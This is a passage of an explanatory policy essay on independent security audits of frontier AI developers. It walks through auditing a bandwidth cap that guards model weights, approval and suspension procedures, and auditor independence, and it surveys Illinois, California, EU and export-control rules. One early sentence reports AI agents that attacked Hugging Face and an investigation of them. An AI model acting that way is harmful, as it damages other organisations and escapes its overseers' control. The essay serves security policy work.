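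They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, and asked for pilots of both. Some parts have been tested. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested software that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems outside normal use. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own investigation of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, which gave the public an account besides OpenAI's. But METR investigated a single incident, while an AAL-3 auditor would follow the whole company for years.

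### An audit of the bandwidth cap

An auditor first has to decide which versions of a model to examine, because a company usually has many, including research copies, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may draw conclusions about a company from its best-behaved version. In the opening case, the research copies matter most, so the audit has to cover every enclave that holds one.

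Suppose the company has adopted the requirement from the earlier example. All its Weight Enclaves together may send out at most 120,000 bits per second, so that a thief would need at least a year to take a 2-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size. The company has three enclaves, each with a limiter set to 40,000 bits per second.

The auditor begins by checking the documents for contradictions. The network drawings show three enclaves, but the list of door permissions includes a fourth room that nobody mentioned. If that room also held the model and sent out 40,000 bits per second, the total outbound rate would be 160,000, and stealing the model would take 289 days instead of 386. The company says the room holds ordinary test servers. The auditor records this explanation and confirms it on site.

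The auditor next checks the configuration, reading the setting directly from each limiter because a screenshot could come from anywhere. The auditor also compares the hash of the limiter's program with the hash of the version that the formal proof covers. Two people should have to approve any change to the setting, so the auditor asks one administrator to try changing it alone. Finally, the auditor counts the cables that pass through each enclave's wall and traces each one to its end.

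For the live test, the auditor picks the day and supplies random data, which nobody can compress. Machines in all three enclaves send it out as fast as they can for 24 hours, and the auditor's counter shows slightly less than the 1.3-gigabyte cap. The auditor then switches the second limiter off and on again. Like many network devices, the limiter has a relay that joins its two sides directly when it loses power, to keep the network running. Traffic passes at the line's full speed of 1 billion bits per second for 40 seconds, until the limiter's program has started.

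Each restart lets out 40 billion bits of the compressed model's 4 trillion, so a thief who could cause 100 restarts would have the whole model. The limiter had passed its 24-hour test, and its proof was correct, but the proof covered only what the program does while it is running.

The auditor also interviews the technicians, one at a time and without their managers. It is better to ask what they do when a transfer takes too long than whether they follow the procedure, because everyone answers yes to the second question. One technician remembers that during a repair in the spring, a colleague connected two switches with a spare cable for an afternoon. The site's log has no entry for this. At 1 billion bits per second, someone could have copied out the compressed model in 67 minutes, so the auditor asks for the repair records and the traffic logs from that day.

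The written finding should be narrow. It gives the date and result of the 24-hour test, the restart fault, the unlogged cable, and the assurance level, which here is AAL-2 at best. It also lists what the auditor didn't examine, such as whether someone could carry a disk out of the building. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft, and would keep its objections on record with the auditor's answers. They also want notes good enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.

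### When to refuse approval

Auditors find faults in every complex system, so a single fault can't be enough to refuse approval. It matters more whether the fault lets model weights leak and whether the company hid it.

| Evidence | Suggested decision |
|---|---|
| One limiter is set to 41,000 instead of 40,000, and the log shows who changed it | Correct the setting and repeat the test |
| A limiter passes unlimited traffic when it restarts | Refuse until the company has repaired all three and the auditor has retested them |
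| A cable bypasses a limiter and is missing from the drawings | Refuse, and search for others |
| The limiter's program matches no approved version | Refuse, and investigate whether weights have already left |
| Log entries are missing for a day on which something unusual happened | Refuse unless other records fill the gap |
| The company won't let the auditor choose the test day or read the device | Refuse, because nobody has verified anything |

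In the last case the auditor has no evidence that the cap fails, but the burden of proof should be on the company because it is asking others to rely on its claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Similarly, accountants may decline to give an opinion on a company's books when they can't get enough evidence.

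Concealment is worse than any of the technical faults. An AAL-2 audit relies on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, so one proven lie about a cable casts doubt on every other answer the auditor accepted without checking.

### Changes that end an approval

An approval is based on the site as it was on the day of the audit, and some findings go out of date much sooner than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about access controls and monitoring to last longer, and those about who makes decisions to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, three would come out between annual audits.

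For the cap, the conditions of an approval might look like this.

| What changes | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| Model: the company trains a version a quarter of the size that is nearly as good | Ends, because stealing it takes 96 days instead of 386 |
| Hardware: technicians replace a limiter or add a cable through the wall | Ends for that enclave until a retest |
| Staff: the two people who approve changes to the cap now report to the same manager | Pauses until the company appoints another approver |
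| Code: the limiter gets a new program | Ends unless the proof still holds, the hashes match and a short live test succeeds |
| Nothing at the site, but someone finds a way to compress models to an eighth of their size | Ends, because the theft now takes 193 days |

Only two of these five events involve the limiters or the wiring. An auditor who watched the network equipment alone would miss the others.

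For the cap, the approval stands as long as the calculated theft time is more than a year, which makes it easy to tell which changes are important. Most requirements have no such numerical threshold. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, while AI auditors haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

They also warn against suspending approval after every relevant change. If a site made 50 such changes a year and lost its approval for three days each time, it would be without approval for 150 days, and its engineers would soon put off useful repairs. The company can avoid most of these suspensions by announcing changes in advance, so that the auditor can review them before they take effect. The approval should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year, to catch small unreported changes.

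### From a repair order to suspension

The SL5 draft doesn't yet cover security assessments, so it has no procedure for withdrawing approval. A reasonable procedure for the restart fault could go as follows.

1. On the day of the finding, the company unplugs the second limiter. The enclave can keep working, but nothing leaves it by network. The repair order names the fault, the person responsible and a deadline of seven days.
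2. If the company misses the deadline, it may not move new models into that enclave or export disks from it.
3. After 30 days, the approval is suspended. The key server stops releasing the key to the weights, so machines that restart can't load the model. The encrypted weights stay where they are.
4. If the company hid the fault, or if it comes back after repair, the approval is withdrawn. The company has to apply again, with a different auditor.

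A separate body should decide whether to renew or withdraw approval, and the auditor should only supply the facts. A site's owner has more reason to threaten or bribe an auditor who can close the site. The company should be able to appeal, but any restriction should stay in force during the appeal because nobody could undo a theft that happened in the meantime.

The key server could enforce expiry by releasing keys only when it has a current approval signed by the deciding body. Approval would then lapse unless someone renewed it, so nobody would need the courage to suspend a powerful company. But this would also let outsiders shut down the site, including an attacker who blocked the renewal. Several organisations should therefore hold shares of the signing key, and machines already running should have a few days to save their results.

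At the earlier estimate of $600 million a year for the chips, each week that a suspension leaves them idle costs about $11.5 million. A regulator will hesitate to impose that cost for a faulty relay, which is a good reason to give it smaller penalties too.

### Who selects, pays and checks the auditor

Thiergart and colleagues let the company's own security chief accredit the site. If a finished hall failed, that person would have to tell their employer that it can't open. When a room holds US government secrets, an official of the responsible agency accredits it, even if a contractor owns and runs it, and can later suspend or revoke the accreditation. A company could likewise give the final decision to an outside body. An American official would still do little to reassure a rival government, which would want a say in choosing the inspectors.

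An outside auditor can still be biased if the company it audits chooses and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most, and pollution readings are easier to recheck than most claims about AI security. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report.

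Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of the audit's result at every level. They point out that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for another contract. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

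Some of these rules are hard to apply in a small industry. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it brings in more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all clients pay the same amount, a firm needs at least seven to keep each one below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each one below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to share one auditor, so the firm would need other business too.

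Auditors also need someone to check them. Investors lost heavily when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, although the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its books. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But financial auditors work in a mature profession with detailed standards, which AI auditors will lack at first.

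Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They want many of its members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest that several governments could appoint and remove them. The board could give a second team the same access as the first and compare their reports. If only the second team had switched the limiter off and on, the board would learn about the auditor as well as the site.

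### What laws and pledges require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law applies to every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

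The audit checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements and follows the safety framework it wrote, so a developer that promises less has an easier audit. A large developer can operate a frontier model in Illinois without a favourable audit, as long as it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer in the opening case might not need an audit, since a company that sells nothing may have less than $500 million in revenue, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents to the state.

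The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and redact the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. The developer would almost certainly redact a finding about the restart fault, for good reasons, but the state might then not know that the weights were at risk. The text protects employees who report dangers only if their job includes managing the risk of serious incidents, so it might not protect the technician who remembered the spare cable.

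California has instead chosen to regulate auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which describes two new state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on both. SB 813 calls on a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. As the group describes them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to recommend how to license auditors.

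Government bodies can also do some of the checking. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's existing transparency act trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended new legislation with security standards and continuing oversight. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York has set up an evaluation centre at a public university to help a new state office review developers' safety frameworks. A public university doesn't need to please developers to get its next contract, but the centre depends partly on donations and should disclose its donors.

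The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, 200 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But they apply to models on the European market, so they probably don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

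Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice also requires signatories to make their board, or a similar body, responsible for assurance that the company manages severe risks properly. An internal audit team that reports to the board could do this work. It could watch the limiters every day and would know the building better than any visitor. Its reports would help the board, but a rival government would have no more reason to trust them than anything else the company writes.

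Congress has not yet required audits. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *United States*, by the lawyer Tam, lists it among several kinds of bipartisan proposal, some of which include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

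Until Congress acts, federal policy depends on promises. The White House accord of September 2026, which no court can enforce, calls for an external auditor and a board committee. That month Anthropic also committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

| Text | What it provides | Force |
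|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an auditor every year from 2028 | Law, with fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state develops standards and registers auditors | Law, aimed at auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | A commission recommends how to license auditors | Law, for a study |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate, restrict and recall models | Law, with large fines |
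| FRONTIER Act | Large developers undergo independent audits | Bill |
| White House accord | Six companies arrange their own controls and audits | Voluntary |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outsiders | Company promises |

Embedded evaluators could come close to AAL-3 if they are allowed to examine anything and stay for years. But if the company selects them, controls what they see and can dismiss them, the arrangement may provide little more assurance than AAL-1. What happens after they find a problem is just as important. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). For example, if an evaluator could only report the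 restart fault, its repair would depend on whether the company valued it more than an uninterrupted week of training.

### Security checks on exported chips

Governments can also require checks through export controls, because a buyer who needs a licence can't get the chips without agreeing to its conditions. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a programme under which approved foreign data centres could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and computer security and accept visits by American officials. The government itself acts as the auditor under this arrangement, and it can enforce the conditions by blocking future shipments.

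In January 2026 the department opened a way for exporters to get licences to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips to confirm their capabilities, and buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures. The independent test covered the chips themselves, which are easier to check than their later use. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the country, but it can't determine who will be using the chip a year later.

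Buyers are much harder to check than chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. In November, members of Congress from both parties pushed for new investigations and stricter export controls.

A country that exports chips also wants something different from the rival in the opening case. It wants to know where its chips are and who uses them, and a site could satisfy the exporter while protecting its model weights badly. The exporter's leverage also fades once a buyer has all the chips it needs. Export conditions would work better as a supplement to audits, for instance by making each new delivery depend on the site's current approval.

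### Box-ticking, leaks and cost

A company can pass an audit and still be insecure. The Dutch certificate company DigiNotar had passed its regular audits before the break-in of 2011. Investigators later found weak passwords, outdated software and servers without virus protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the goals of an audit and leaving the methods flexible, so that companies can't prepare for a known list of tests. In the example, the auditor switched off the limiter even though no checklist required it. With flexible methods, two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same site, which is another reason to have a board repeat some of their work.

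Large companies can also weaken audits by helping to write rules that suit them. Broadband Breakfast reports that a paper co-written by Bogen warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that keep smaller competitors out. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 million in revenue 5%. Exempting small companies avoids this burden, though a small company could still hold a dangerous model. Requiring audits based on a model's capabilities, with a public subsidy to help pay for them, would close that gap.

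Auditors can leak secrets too, and each one allowed to read the weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different tiers of access, having them work in secure rooms, and limiting how long and how much they can read. The best protection is a test that doesn't require access to the secret. For example, the auditor of the bandwidth cap used random data and didn't need to see the weights. It is harder to audit the model's behaviour without exposing secrets.

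There are also too few auditors. People who understand frontier AI systems often come from the companies that need auditing, and many own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, and would train academic researchers to do audits alongside their other work. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an unwelcome report. If a law required AAL-3 audits before enough people could do them, companies would probably get AAL-1 audits labelled as AAL-3.

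The auditor's fee is a minor cost for a large developer. If 20 engineers who each cost $500,000 a year spend two months helping with an AAL-2 audit, that adds about $1.7 million, more than the minimum fee. One week of idle chips costs almost seven times as much as the engineers' time. The auditor should therefore test one enclave at a time where possible and run the restart test during planned repairs. The 24-hour test needs all three enclaves, but the chips can keep training while the outgoing lines are filled with random data.
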